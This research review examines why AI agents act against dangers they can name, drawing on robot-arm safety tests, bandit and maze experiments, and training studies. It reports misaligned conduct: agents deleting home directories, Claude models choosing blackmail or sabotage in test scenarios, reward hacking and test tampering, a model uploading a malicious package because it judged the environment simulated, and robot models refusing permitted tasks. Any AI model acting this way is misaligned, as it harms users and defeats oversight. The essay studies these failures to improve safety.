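The strongest recent models appear to act more safely, but the evidence doesn't show whether the gap between naming a danger and avoiding it has narrowed. In *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six current models controlled robot arms in 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. In some tasks the instruction was harmful, such as putting a phone in water. In others the danger came from carrying out the instruction or appeared partway through, as when a cat jumped into a basket just as the robot was about to drop a dumbbell into it. People judged each run and also counted near-harms, such as carrying a knife over somebody's hand.

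| Model (simulated tasks) | Harm | Harm with safeguards | Safe success | Safe success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0.0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

Zhu and colleagues didn't test separately whether the models recognised these dangers, but their results still limit how large the gap between recognising a danger and avoiding it could be. GPT-6 Astra caused harm in at most 11 percent of runs, so even if it recognised every danger, it knowingly caused harm no more often than that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went ahead despite recognising the danger in at least 70 percent of the cases that Tang and colleagues collected. But Tang and colleagues had picked situations where agents had already failed, and they counted much smaller risks as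 failures, so the two figures don't measure the improvement between generations. Measuring that would require testing both recognition and conduct in old and new models on the same cases, which none of these experiments did.

Recent models were not always safe. GPT-6 Luna caused harm in 61 percent of simulated runs, and Grok 4.7 did so in 10 of 13 runs on the physical robot. Some of the harm came from clumsiness, which has little to do with ignoring a known danger. GPT-6 Luna knocked things over, and Grok 4.7 struck the table and a camera.

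The models did worst on tasks where the instruction was harmless but there was a danger along the way. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, carried a cup of milk straight over a power strip. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that models rarely plan for safety unless they have an explicit policy. Their safeguards are a written safety policy and a second model that checks the task, each action and each release of the gripper against that policy. Since the planning model also reads the policy, we can't tell how much each part contributed. The policy by itself seems to have had some effect, because the reviewer blocked only about half of the harmful instructions, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest themselves.

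With the safeguards, four of the five models on the physical robot caused no harm in 13 runs. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a robot that causes harm in 20 percent of runs would still complete 13 runs without harm about one time in 18.

Those four models were also too cautious in the physical tests. None of them handed a small knife to a person safely or moved a cleaver around somebody's hand. Some lifted the arm and then declined, and many never started. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely refused such tasks. A separate robot service, the Dream API, caused no harm in an adapted set of simulated tasks, but it completed only 28 percent of them safely.

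For coding agents, the evidence of progress is weaker. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 oversteps the user's intentions more often than GPT-5.5 does, and it seems to have deleted most of the home directories by accident, because it failed to predict what its actions would do. A model that knows such a deletion is dangerous can still cause one if it doesn't realise that its action will have that effect.

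## Why does knowledge that a model has fail to decide what it does?

An agent can also cause a loss that it is able to predict. Suppose an agent told to free up disk space deletes a folder named "old" without looking inside, and the folder held the only copy of someone's photographs. When asked whether it is safe to delete folders unchecked, the same model answers no.

There are at least four possible explanations. The model may not recall in the middle of the task that deleting the folder is dangerous, because its prompt is full of folder sizes and doesn't mention risk. It may recall the danger but delete the folder anyway, because finishing the task has more influence on its choice. It may have learned caution for only one kind of output, such as answers to people, and not for delete commands. Or it may never have had the knowledge, and only appeared to have it on the test because it produced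 a stock phrase about risk that it would apply to any deletion.

| Explanation | What the model's reasoning should show | What should close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't recall the danger | No mention of the danger | A reminder that adds no information |
| The goal outweighs the danger | The danger, followed by the risky action | Less pressure to finish, or more weight on avoiding harm |
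| The model learned caution in another format | Caution when it writes to a person, but not when it calls a tool | Training that includes tools |
| The test credits missing knowledge | The same warning for harmless actions | A test that includes harmless actions |

Several of these explanations could apply to the same mistake, and many results fit more than one. For example, in tests by Tang and colleagues, agents became much safer when the same model checked each action for risk. This suggests that the agents hadn't recalled the risk, but a warning may also make an agent give caution more weight.

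### Working out the right button and pressing another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, largely removed the problem of recall by having a model write out what it needed to know just before each action. The model played a game with several buttons, each of which paid random rewards around its own unknown average. It had 50 presses to earn as much as possible, so it had to find the good buttons without wasting too many presses on bad ones. A standard rule for this, called UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest:

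score(a) = average reward from a so far + α √(log t / N(a))

Here t is the number of steps so far, N(a) is how often the player has pressed button a, and α sets how strongly the rule favours buttons with few presses. Suppose α is 1, and one button has given an average reward of 0.5 over four presses while another gave 0.3 on its only press. Their scores are about 1.13 and 1.57, so the player presses the second button and learns more about it. An unpressed button has an infinite score, so the player tries every button once before repeating any.

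At each step, the language model Gemma2 27B had to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Schmied and colleagues counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button. Over 64 games, the reasoning was correct in about 90 percent of steps (this figure is from the paper's results table; the text gives 87 and 89 percent in different places). But the model pressed the button it had scored highest in only 24 percent of those steps. In 64 percent of them, it made a "greedy" choice, pressing the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried.

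This result shows that the models strongly and persistently avoid untried buttons, but it doesn't show that they generally fail to act on their own reasoning. The highest-scoring button among those already tried can differ from the highest-scoring button overall only if some button is still untried, so every greedy mistake was a failure to try something new. An untried button stays untried until the model presses it, so the same avoidance counts as a new mistake at every step. In games with ten buttons, the models typically stopped trying new ones after about ten steps, and this habit could then produce up to 40 mistakes in a game.

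Poor recall can't explain this aversion, because the right answer appeared in the text just before the action. A difference in format is also an unlikely cause, since the action was a short piece of text in the same reply. Schmied and colleagues tried stronger instructions too, including hints that a button with an infinite score is always better than the others, and got similar results. That leaves two possibilities. The attraction of a button that had already given a reward may have outweighed the calculation, or the model may have done the calculation without using it to choose a button. When a program made the models press every button once at the start, their results improved greatly, so they could choose fairly well when they didn't have to explore.

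The smallest model, Gemma2 2B, had a cruder habit of pressing whichever button appeared repeatedly in its history, even if that button gave low rewards. It did this in 96 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent for the 27B model. This resembles the car that keeps braking because it has just braked. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the habit may come from supervised pretraining, although the small model may also be too weak for the task. In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in small agents that search scientific papers. An agent may correctly identify the section that contains the answer, then repeat the search that has just failed. They attribute this to a knowing-doing gap but don't measure the gap.

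Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the 2B and 9B models on their own reasoning and actions, with the game's payouts as the reward. In games with ten buttons, the 2B model tried about 40 percent of the buttons before training, and training raised this share by 12 percentage points. Adding a reward for pressing an untried button raised the share to about 70 percent. The model also became less likely to repeat the most frequent button, except when the history contained many repetitions.

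In tic-tac-toe, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the 2B model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, it rose from −0.95 to 0. The model needed a list of the legal moves in its prompt to play this well.

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but it doesn't report the gap after training. It measured the gap only in the 27B model, because the smaller models struggled with the calculation, and reports training results only for the smaller models. Training clearly made the 2B model explore more, and the 27B model may have needed to explore more as well.

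Training on passive data also worked. Schmied and colleagues recorded 32,000 games played by the UCB rule and trained a model to imitate them. The model did about as well as the rule, whether or not the recordings included the written calculations. So in this game, a model could learn to press untried buttons from recordings of a player pressing them, without acting itself, even though knowing the formula wasn't enough.

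### Comparing an agent's moves with what it seems to believe

Researchers can also look for unused knowledge inside the network. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an openly available reasoning model from OpenAI, in a small maze drawn in text. The agent had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, it saw the whole maze but not its earlier moves, wrote out its reasoning, and moved up, down, left or right. Okcu and colleagues analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts. They also made the model choose a move for each decision before reasoning.

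To estimate what the model believed about its situation, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to read three things from the network's internal activity: where the agent was, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. The probes' answers give a probability q(s) for every possible situation s, which is the decoded belief. Okcu and colleagues then used the agent's moves to infer how much it valued each situation, written g(s). If T(s, a) is the situation that follows when the agent takes action a in situation s, the belief-action gap is

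R = maxₐ′ Σₛ q(s) · g(T(s, a′)) − Σₛ q(s) · g(T(s, a))

This gap is the value the agent gives up, on average under the decoded belief, by taking action a instead of the best action. Suppose the decoded belief gives a 70 percent chance that the agent is in one cell and a 30 percent chance that it is in the next. Moving up leads to a situation worth 2 from the first cell and 0 from the second, so its average value is 1.4. Moving right leads to a situation worth 1 from either cell. If the agent moves right, the gap is 1.4 − 1 = 0.4.

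The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, but the decoded belief became less certain. Its entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread, rose from 1.49 to 2.09. Reasoning therefore brought the agent's moves closer to those implied by the decoded belief, but apparently not by giving the model a clearer estimate of its position. Perhaps the network's activity at the end of reasoning represents the chosen move more than the position.

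The size of the gap depends heavily on the inferred values, which are poor estimates. On situations left out of its training, the value model correctly predicted 29.2 percent of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent after, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four moves. A large gap could therefore mean that the agent acted against its preferences, or that the researchers estimated those preferences badly. They also fitted separate value models before and after reasoning, each with its own scale, so the change of scale could explain part of the fall in the gap.

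A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information. In a separate experiment in a four-room maze, Okcu and colleagues trained the same kind of value model on the best moves, as calculated by a planning program, instead of on the agent's own moves, and its accuracy rose from 45.4 to 96.0 percent. The network's activity therefore contained enough information to work out a good move nearly every time. But the planning program supplied the right answers during training, so we can't conclude that the language model had worked them out itself.

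Asking the model simple questions gives more direct evidence. In three cases, the model tried to walk into a wall, but when asked separately about the same maze, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. These could be failures of recall, because the question may have brought up something the model hadn't considered when it chose its move. The researchers picked out these cases because they were failures, so they don't show how common the problem is.

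Okcu and colleagues also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned. The preference changed 682 times in decisions where they had asked the model six questions about the current situation. At least one of its answers became right or wrong at the same time in only 14 of those changes. Most of the changes therefore didn't come from gaining or losing knowledge that the six questions covered.

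The model's written reasoning did strongly affect its move. The researchers interrupted the reasoning and added one sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched to that move if it had given its first choice a probability below 70 percent, and it still switched 62.5 percent of the time if that probability was at least 95 percent. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6 percent of the time. Pushing the network's internal activity towards a different move worked in 3.6 percent of cases, no better than pushing it in a random direction.

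This is very different from the button game, in which Gemma2 worked out the right answer and then pressed another button. The contrast could arise because the added sentence named a move outright, whereas the button scores still had to be compared, or because gpt-oss-20b is a newer model, built to reason step by step before it answers. If gpt-oss-20b treats warnings as it treats suggested moves, mentioning a danger in its written reasoning should often change what it does, but this study didn't test any danger worse than bumping into a wall.

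### From conversation to tools

A model may also be cautious in conversation but not when it uses tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts and found that a model's rate of refusing unsafe requests in chat poorly predicted how safely it used tools. In the worst case, the difference between chat and tool use equaled 66 percent of the requests the model had refused in chat.

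In four of the five models the study tested, the internal signal that accompanies a refusal in chat was weaker when the model was choosing an action, and a weaker signal made an unsafe tool call more likely. One would expect this if the models had learned to refuse mainly in conversation. But the weakened signal explains only part of the problem, because restoring it prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models. When it did prevent one, the model usually dropped the call instead of making a safe one.

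Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested whether training a model in conversation can change what it does with tools. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They report that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. This kind of training had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but Claude 4 still sometimes chose blackmail when acting as an agent.

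Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation, in scenarios very similar to the test, reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. With new examples in which the AI also explained the values behind its choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much of this new data, it fell to about 1 percent.

Another dataset did equally well with 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the large set of similar scenarios. It consisted entirely of conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. The AI never used a tool or faced the dilemma itself. Claude had rewritten the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19 percent. The format was the same in both cases, so the difference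 must have come from the quality of the advice.

These results rule out a strict barrier between conversation and tools, but the format still made some difference. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to the conversations used for safety training, and misconduct fell substantially even though the tools were of no use for the users' requests. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research if the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on its pretraining and behaves like the AIs in the stories it was trained on, many of which are science fiction about AIs that turn against people.

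Not all of the improvement carried over to new situations. Training on scenarios similar to the test reduced misconduct in that test but not in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. In a follow-up, Anthropic reports concerning behaviour in new simulated deployments. The researchers looked for scenarios where it might occur, so their findings don't measure how common it is.

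All of these scenarios also test a moral choice in which the harm is fairly obvious. An agent that has learned to refuse blackmail could still delete a folder without checking it, because that mistake requires no bad intention. None of these experiments tested whether good advice about careless deletion makes an agent check the folder first.

### Documents that change what a model does

Documents that contain neither conversations nor demonstrations can also change what a model does. In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported preliminary experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the task's purpose, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They had a language model write two large collections of documents, one describing a fictional world in which Claude often reward hacks and the other a world in which it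 never does. The documents discussed reward hacking without giving examples of it.

The researchers trained models of several sizes on one collection or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat a little. One task was to write a favourable review of a phone, and a model failed if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down its faults. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent after training on documents about a cheating Claude, and fell from 4.7 to 3.5 percent after training on documents about an honest one. A separate model, Haiku, changed in the same way. However, one of the larger models didn't cheat more after training on the documents about cheating, and the smallest, which had trouble staying on task, didn't cheat less after training on the documents about honesty.

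Training on the documents about cheating had a tiny effect on serious cheating. Haiku tried to tamper with the tests that graded its code in 0.09 percent of cases after this training, compared with 0.02 percent without it. Realistic further training reduced the tampering to about zero. Some of the milder effects survived but were much weaker.

The models' written reasoning didn't always change in the same direction as their behavior. In the largest model, documents about an honest Claude reduced cheating, but the share of answers with reasoning about how to get a high reward rose from 0.5 to 2.2 percent. Some of those documents had explained that doing what the user wants is the best way to earn a reward. A reader who judged the model only by its reasoning might have thought it had become less trustworthy.

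Kutasov and colleagues got larger effects in the opposite direction by training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories in which AIs behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not written around blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. The benefits also persisted through later reinforcement learning. Documents taught the constitution's contents better than conversations with the same information, but the difference was smaller for open-ended questions, which depend more on how the model behaves. Anthropic also reports, in a summary of research on "model spec midtraining", that teaching a model the contents of such a document improves how it generalises from later alignment training.

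So text alone can change how a model acts in situations the text doesn't describe. But these documents described what kind of AI Claude is, not the consequences of particular actions. A closer test for dangerous actions would be to invent a command, train a model on manuals and accident reports that mention the command also erases backups, and see whether an agent avoids it when the backups matter. Hu and colleagues also used between 92 and 150 million tokens on a single subject, and few real dangers have that much written about them on the internet.

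### Which explanations fit, and how to separate the rest

For agents that use tools, the best-supported explanation is that models learn to be cautious in particular kinds of situation. This explains the poor match between refusals in chat and safe tool use, the effect of adding unused tools to training, and the effect of the AI's name. These situations differ in more than format, because training on conversations with well-explained advice did improve how models acted with tools. Where a model learns to apply caution seems to depend on how varied its training was and whether it learned the reasons for caution.

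Poor recall probably contributes to the problem, since the checker helped so much in the tests by Tang and colleagues and one sentence easily redirected gpt-oss-20b. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma2 acted against a calculation it had just written. Missing knowledge inflates some of the measured gaps, especially in tests without harmless cases, but it doesn't explain why a model refuses a request in chat and carries out a similar one with a tool.

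There is less direct evidence that a goal outweighs a known danger. Cartagena and Teixeira saw models refuse a request in words but carry it out with their tools. The goal may have outweighed the danger in these cases, but a model could also have recognised the problem only after making the call. To test properly whether a goal outweighs a known danger, researchers would have to vary the strength of the goal without changing what the agent is allowed to do.

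One experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would use pairs of disks that call for the same command, where a folder contains junk on one disk and the only copy of somebody's photographs on the other. The researchers would first ask the model about both and keep only the pairs where it correctly tells the harmful deletion from the harmless one. This would exclude models that call every deletion risky. They would then change three things independently:

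- Just before the deletion, the model either does or doesn't have to state what the command will remove, with no advice to be careful.
- The task is either urgent or not, with the same rules about what the agent may delete.
- The model either runs the command itself or writes it out for a person who will run it immediately.

If stating the folder's contents is enough to stop the model from deleting the photographs, the model had failed to recall what the folder held. If it writes that the folder holds the only copy, but still deletes it only when the task is urgent, the goal outweighed the danger. If it warns the person against the command but runs the same command itself, its caution depends on the format. Every condition needs the disks with junk, because a question about the folder might make the model reluctant to delete anything.

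## What does training on an agent's own actions add, and does it carry over to new settings?

In the button game, reinforcement learning made a language model explore more, but so did imitating recordings of a good player. Researchers disagree about how much a model has to learn from its own actions. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that future agents will have to learn mainly from their own actions. Others think that a model gets most of its knowledge from passive pretraining, and that practice mainly teaches it to use that knowledge.

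### The case for experience

Silver and Sutton argue that a model can become competent at many things by imitating people, but that human records don't contain theorems or technologies nobody has discovered yet. They add that developers have already used most of the data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. A fixed method for generating artificial data won't help for long, because an improving model soon outgrows it. The data therefore have to improve as the agent does, and Silver and Sutton think only the agent's own interaction with its environment can provide such data.

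AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more by working with a system that checks proofs, and became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the environment. Developers often reward a model because a person likes its answer, before anyone has acted on it. That person can't reward a good plan if they don't see its merits. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but the people who ate the cake can give more informative feedback. A model that learns to reason like people will also pick up their mistakes. If it had learned from the experts of 5,000 years ago, it might have explained physical events by spirits, and it would have needed contact with the real world to discover the error.

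AlphaProof is an unusually favourable case, because a proof checker is reliable and a failed proof does no damage. Silver and Sutton also accept that human data gave language models a breadth that earlier game-playing agents lacked. Much of their argument is about surpassing people, which an agent doesn't need to do to leave a user's photographs alone. The better reason for that agent to learn from its own actions is that human records may not include the mistakes it tends to make.

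### The case that practice draws on what a model already knows

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does at least occasionally. For example, in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method for language models, the model attempts the same task several times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the actions in the better-than-average attempts more likely and those in the others less likely. If every attempt fails, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing about how to succeed.

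Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each task. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the model will succeed at least once on about 82 percent of tasks. If the chance is 0.1 percent, it will do so on fewer than 2 percent. The model's initial skill, which comes largely from passive data, therefore determines how much it can learn from practice. The retraining proof by Douglas and colleagues requires a similar condition.

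Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 papers, by Yue and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. In these papers, reinforcement learning made models more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but could reduce the number of problems they solved when given many attempts. But it also cites *ProRL*, in which longer training under tighter control increased the range of problems a model could solve.

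### Trying the actions that the expert didn't take

Many tasks have no reliable score to use as a reward. For instance, a website may accept a form without showing whether every entry was correct. But the page that appears after a click contains information about what the click did. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, used this information to train agents without rewards.

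They began with expert demonstrations. At each step, they also tried several actions the expert hadn't taken and recorded what happened. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, they had 21,031 expert steps. Using the expert's action and eight alternatives at each step gave them 189,279 examples of an action and its result.

They tried two ways of learning from such examples. In implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the next state s′ from the current state s and the action a, by minimising

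−Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

After learning what actions lead to, the same network learns to imitate the expert. On a flight-booking site, for example, it might learn what error message follows an invalid date before it learns how to book a flight. In self-reflection, the model uses the outcomes of the expert's action and the alternatives to explain why the expert's action was better. It then learns to produce both the explanation and the action. In a web shop, the explanation might be that a $30 red shirt is over the customer's $20 limit.

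Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared world modelling and self-reflection with ordinary behaviour cloning in eight environments, including web shopping, travel planning and customer service. They used three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and the same number of training steps for each method. Both methods did better than cloning in all 24 combinations of model and environment. The average gain was 5.0 points for world modelling and 6.5 for self-reflection.

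Self-reflection seems to have helped only when the explanations were based on the results of actions. In the web shop, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 47 percent of the time after cloning alone. Training on explanations written without seeing the alternatives or their results lowered this to 25 percent, while training on explanations based on the results raised it to 58 percent.

The agents still had very limited experience of their own mistakes. They took only one step away from the expert's path, so they never had to deal with a mistake over several steps. For world modelling in ALFWorld, the alternatives were random choices from the permitted actions, which may not be the mistakes the model itself would make. Trying nine actions from the same point also requires returning to that point each time, which is easy in a simulation but impossible after an action that can't be undone,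 such as permanently deleting a folder.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues then applied GRPO in three of the environments. Models that had learned from the alternative actions still outperformed those that had only imitated the expert. Models trained with GRPO without any demonstrations did worst in all three, and their training was unstable. This fits the view that practice works best when a model has already learned a lot from passive data.

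### Learning to predict what the terminal prints

When developers fine-tune a model on recorded terminal sessions, they usually train it to reproduce only the commands. The model can read the computer's output, but it doesn't learn to predict it, because a deployed agent never has to write it. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues changed this with a method called ActObs, which minimises

L = −[ Σ_commands log p(token) + λ · Σ_output log p(token) ] / (N_commands + λ · N_output)

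Here p(token) is the probability the model assigns to a token given everything before it. The first sum covers the N_commands tokens the recorded agent wrote, including its reasoning, and the second covers the N_output tokens of terminal output. With λ = 0, this is ordinary behaviour cloning. ActObs sets λ to 1, so the two kinds of token count equally.

The researchers first trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters passively, on 50,000 terminal sessions recorded from another model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Terminal output made up about 45 percent of the text. One group was trained on the commands alone and the other with ActObs. They then trained both groups in the same way, using GRPO on 2,392 tasks in isolated containers. A program marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and predictions weren't rewarded.

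The models attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that weren't in the training data, with 16 attempts at each task. The table shows the results before and after reinforcement learning. The last column gives the share of tasks the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model and training data | Success at one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, commands only | 4.5% → 5.6% | 16.9% → 18.0% |
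| 4B, ActObs | 4.4% → 7.2% | 18.0% → 19.1% |
| 8B, commands only | 9.2% → 12.3% | 24.7% → 23.6% |
| 8B, ActObs | 7.9% → 11.0% | 22.5% → 27.0% |

With the smaller model, ActObs made no difference at one attempt before reinforcement learning but was clearly ahead afterwards. With the larger model, it stayed 1.3 points behind at one attempt but solved a wider range of tasks after reinforcement learning. Intermediate values of λ gave intermediate results at eight attempts, so the differences are less likely to be due to chance.

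ActObs's lead at 16 attempts is still small: it solved 24 tasks and the other model solved 21. ActObs solved five tasks that the other model didn't, and the other model solved two that ActObs didn't. If each of these seven tasks was equally likely to be solved by either model alone, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45 percent of the time. The paper's margins of error cover variation between attempts but not between training runs, so another training run might give a different result.

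### Imitation can damage knowledge of consequences

Training on commands alone made a model worse at predicting terminal output. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to each token the terminal printed in 300 sessions held out of training. ActObs improved these predictions. Part of the improvement came from predicting a fixed heading that starts every output, but the model also got better at predicting error messages and other variable text.

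Each training step changes the network's parameters in a direction that reduces its errors. At first, the direction that improved imitation of commands was much the same as the one that improved prediction of output, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The similarity fell to about 0 within the first 10 to 20 of the 781 steps. From then on, getting better at imitation no longer made the model better at prediction. This explains why prediction stopped improving, but not why it got worse. Later steps probably overwrote some of what the model had known.

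So an agent may know less about consequences after it has learned to imitate competent behaviour. If researchers test what a model knows before this training and how it acts afterwards, some apparent gaps between knowing and doing could be cases of lost knowledge. But a model can predict a command's exact output without understanding what the command does. For example, a successful delete command usually prints nothing, whatever it deletes.

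It's also uncertain whether better predictions caused the better results after reinforcement learning. Before that stage, single-attempt success fell from 7.9 to 3.7 percent when the researchers paired commands with output from other sessions, but it stayed at 7.9 percent when they used computer logs unrelated to the commands. They report no results after reinforcement learning for either comparison, so the unrelated logs might have helped at that stage too.

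The order of training also mattered. After reinforcement learning, models that had first learned to predict output and then to imitate commands did no better when given 16 attempts than models that had learned only the commands. World modelling in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* used the same order but worked well, possibly because its examples included actions the expert had avoided, whereas the terminal sessions showed only the results of what the recorded agent did.

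### What practice changed

The agents largely stopped repeating failed commands once they had practised. After imitating commands alone, an agent responded to an error by typing the same command again 55.5 percent of the time, up from 40.5 percent for the original model. This habit resembles that of the cloned car that kept braking. Reinforcement learning reduced the rate to 0.7 percent. With ActObs, it fell from 51.9 to 0.9 percent.

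Practice did much less to widen the range of tasks the models could solve. The original 8-billion-parameter model solved 11.2 percent of the Terminal-Bench tasks within 16 attempts. Imitating commands raised this to 24.7 percent, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. This is consistent with passive data supplying the abilities and practice making them reliable.

The ActObs result is more favourable to Silver and Sutton. After practice, this model solved three tasks that all the models had failed before reinforcement learning, in a combined 64 attempts at each task. But this doesn't prove that practice created a new ability. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has about a 53 percent chance of failing 64 times in a row, so practice may just have made a very rare success more common.

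### Do the lessons carry over?

Reinforcement learning in a terminal also made the models better at editing code, although it included none of the tasks in the code-editing test, aider-polyglot. The test has 225 tasks in six programming languages. For the smaller model trained on commands alone, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on one attempt from 1.4 to 9.7 percent. For the same model trained with ActObs, the rate rose from 1.0 to 13.9 percent. The larger model improved from 3.9 to 12.7 percent with commands alone and from 4.4 to 14.2 percent with ActObs.

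These gains are large compared with the starting scores. Some of the improvement may have come from following the required format more reliably, since imitation had left the smaller model below its original score of 3.0 percent. Terminal work and code editing also have a lot in common, so this tests transfer only between fairly similar settings.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested their agents in new conditions, but without reinforcement learning. In ALFWorld, the agents worked in unfamiliar surroundings. In BFCLv3, a test of tool use, a tool or a necessary piece of information was missing, or the text was very long. In SearchQA, they answered questions from other collections and were scored on how closely their answers matched the correct ones. The table gives the scores of the 8-billion-parameter model.

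| Test | Behaviour cloning | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ALFWorld, new | 63.3 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| BFCLv3, familiar | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| BFCLv3, new | 6.7 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| SearchQA, familiar | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| SearchQA, new | 47.4 | 49.6 | 50.7 |

The most impressive result is on ALFWorld, where the cloned agent scored 17 points lower in new surroundings and the agent with world modelling scored only 8 points lower. This may be because opening a cupboard has much the same effect in any room, so what the agent learned about actions still applied. The gains were much smaller when the tools themselves changed, and even the best agent of any size succeeded less than 14 percent of the time. Every method scored higher on SearchQA's new questions than on its familiar ones, so we can learn little from it about how agents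 cope with unfamiliar conditions.

All of these scores measure how well the agents completed their tasks, not how much harm they did along the way. An older paper, *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Kenton et al., 2019), did measure harm. It trained agents in a limited number of environments and then placed them in new ones, where agents that had performed perfectly in training could still fail catastrophically.

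In a simple grid world, Kenton and colleagues greatly reduced these catastrophes by averaging the outputs of several networks, or by adding a classifier that blocked dangerous actions. Similar methods didn't significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun, a more complex video game, but disagreement between the networks helped predict catastrophes a few steps ahead, which could give a person time to step in. These results show that an agent can behave perfectly in training and still be unsafe in new settings. But the networks were small and had no pretraining, so the results may not apply to language models, which have read about many dangers before they first act.

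### When the lesson costs too much

Learning from experience works badly when the most important experience would cause unacceptable harm. The terminal agents practised on 2,392 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 38,272 attempts per pass through the tasks. If one attempt in 10,000 ended in permanent loss, the agents would cause about four losses per pass. Such losses are harmless in a disposable container but would be unacceptable on real users' computers.

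An agent trained in a container also learns about a danger only if the container holds something to lose and the reward reflects the loss. If the scoring program checks only whether the task succeeded, an agent can delete an unrelated folder and still get full marks. The agent might even learn to be careless, because checking takes time and earns no reward. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5.3-Codex for leaving users' edits alone, but OpenAI first had to know that those edits were in danger.

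An agent's own experience can mislead it even when every loss counts against it. Suppose deleting a folder without checking it has a 1 percent chance of destroying something valuable. An agent has about a 37 percent chance of deleting 100 unchecked folders without a loss. Until the first loss, checking looks like a waste of time. Pretraining has an advantage here, because the record of other people's accidents is much larger than any one agent's experience.

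Practising in simulations could also lead a model to discount real dangers. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to the real public index from which programmers download Python software. According to Anthropic, the model had reasoned that this would be an attack if the environment were real, but concluded that it was simulated. The model therefore recognised the consequence but went ahead because it believed nothing was real. We don't know whether earlier training in simulations caused this mistake.

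Silver and Sutton suggest that users could report how satisfied they are while an agent learns, so that its developers can correct a reward that trains the wrong behavior. This is reasonable for fitness advice or language lessons, where one bad recommendation does little harm, but it comes too late if the agent has already deleted someone's only photographs. Physics World, reporting on a talk by Silver, compares learning from experience to a baby exploring its world. In Adolph's experiments, babies exploring the edge of a gap often fell, but an experimenter was there to catch them.

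### Learning about a danger without causing it

Having a person review an action before it takes effect can limit the harm from mistakes. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used the corrections that programmers at Tencent Cloud made to a code-completion model's suggestions. Once a programmer has finished with a passage, their system trains the model to suggest the code that ended up there. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent, and Dong and colleagues report that the improvement extended to outside users.

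A bad suggestion wastes only a few seconds of a programmer's time, so the model can learn from many of them. However, this works only for dangers that the programmer notices, and code that people accept may still be unsafe. It would also be hard for a person to check every command of an agent that runs hundreds of them.

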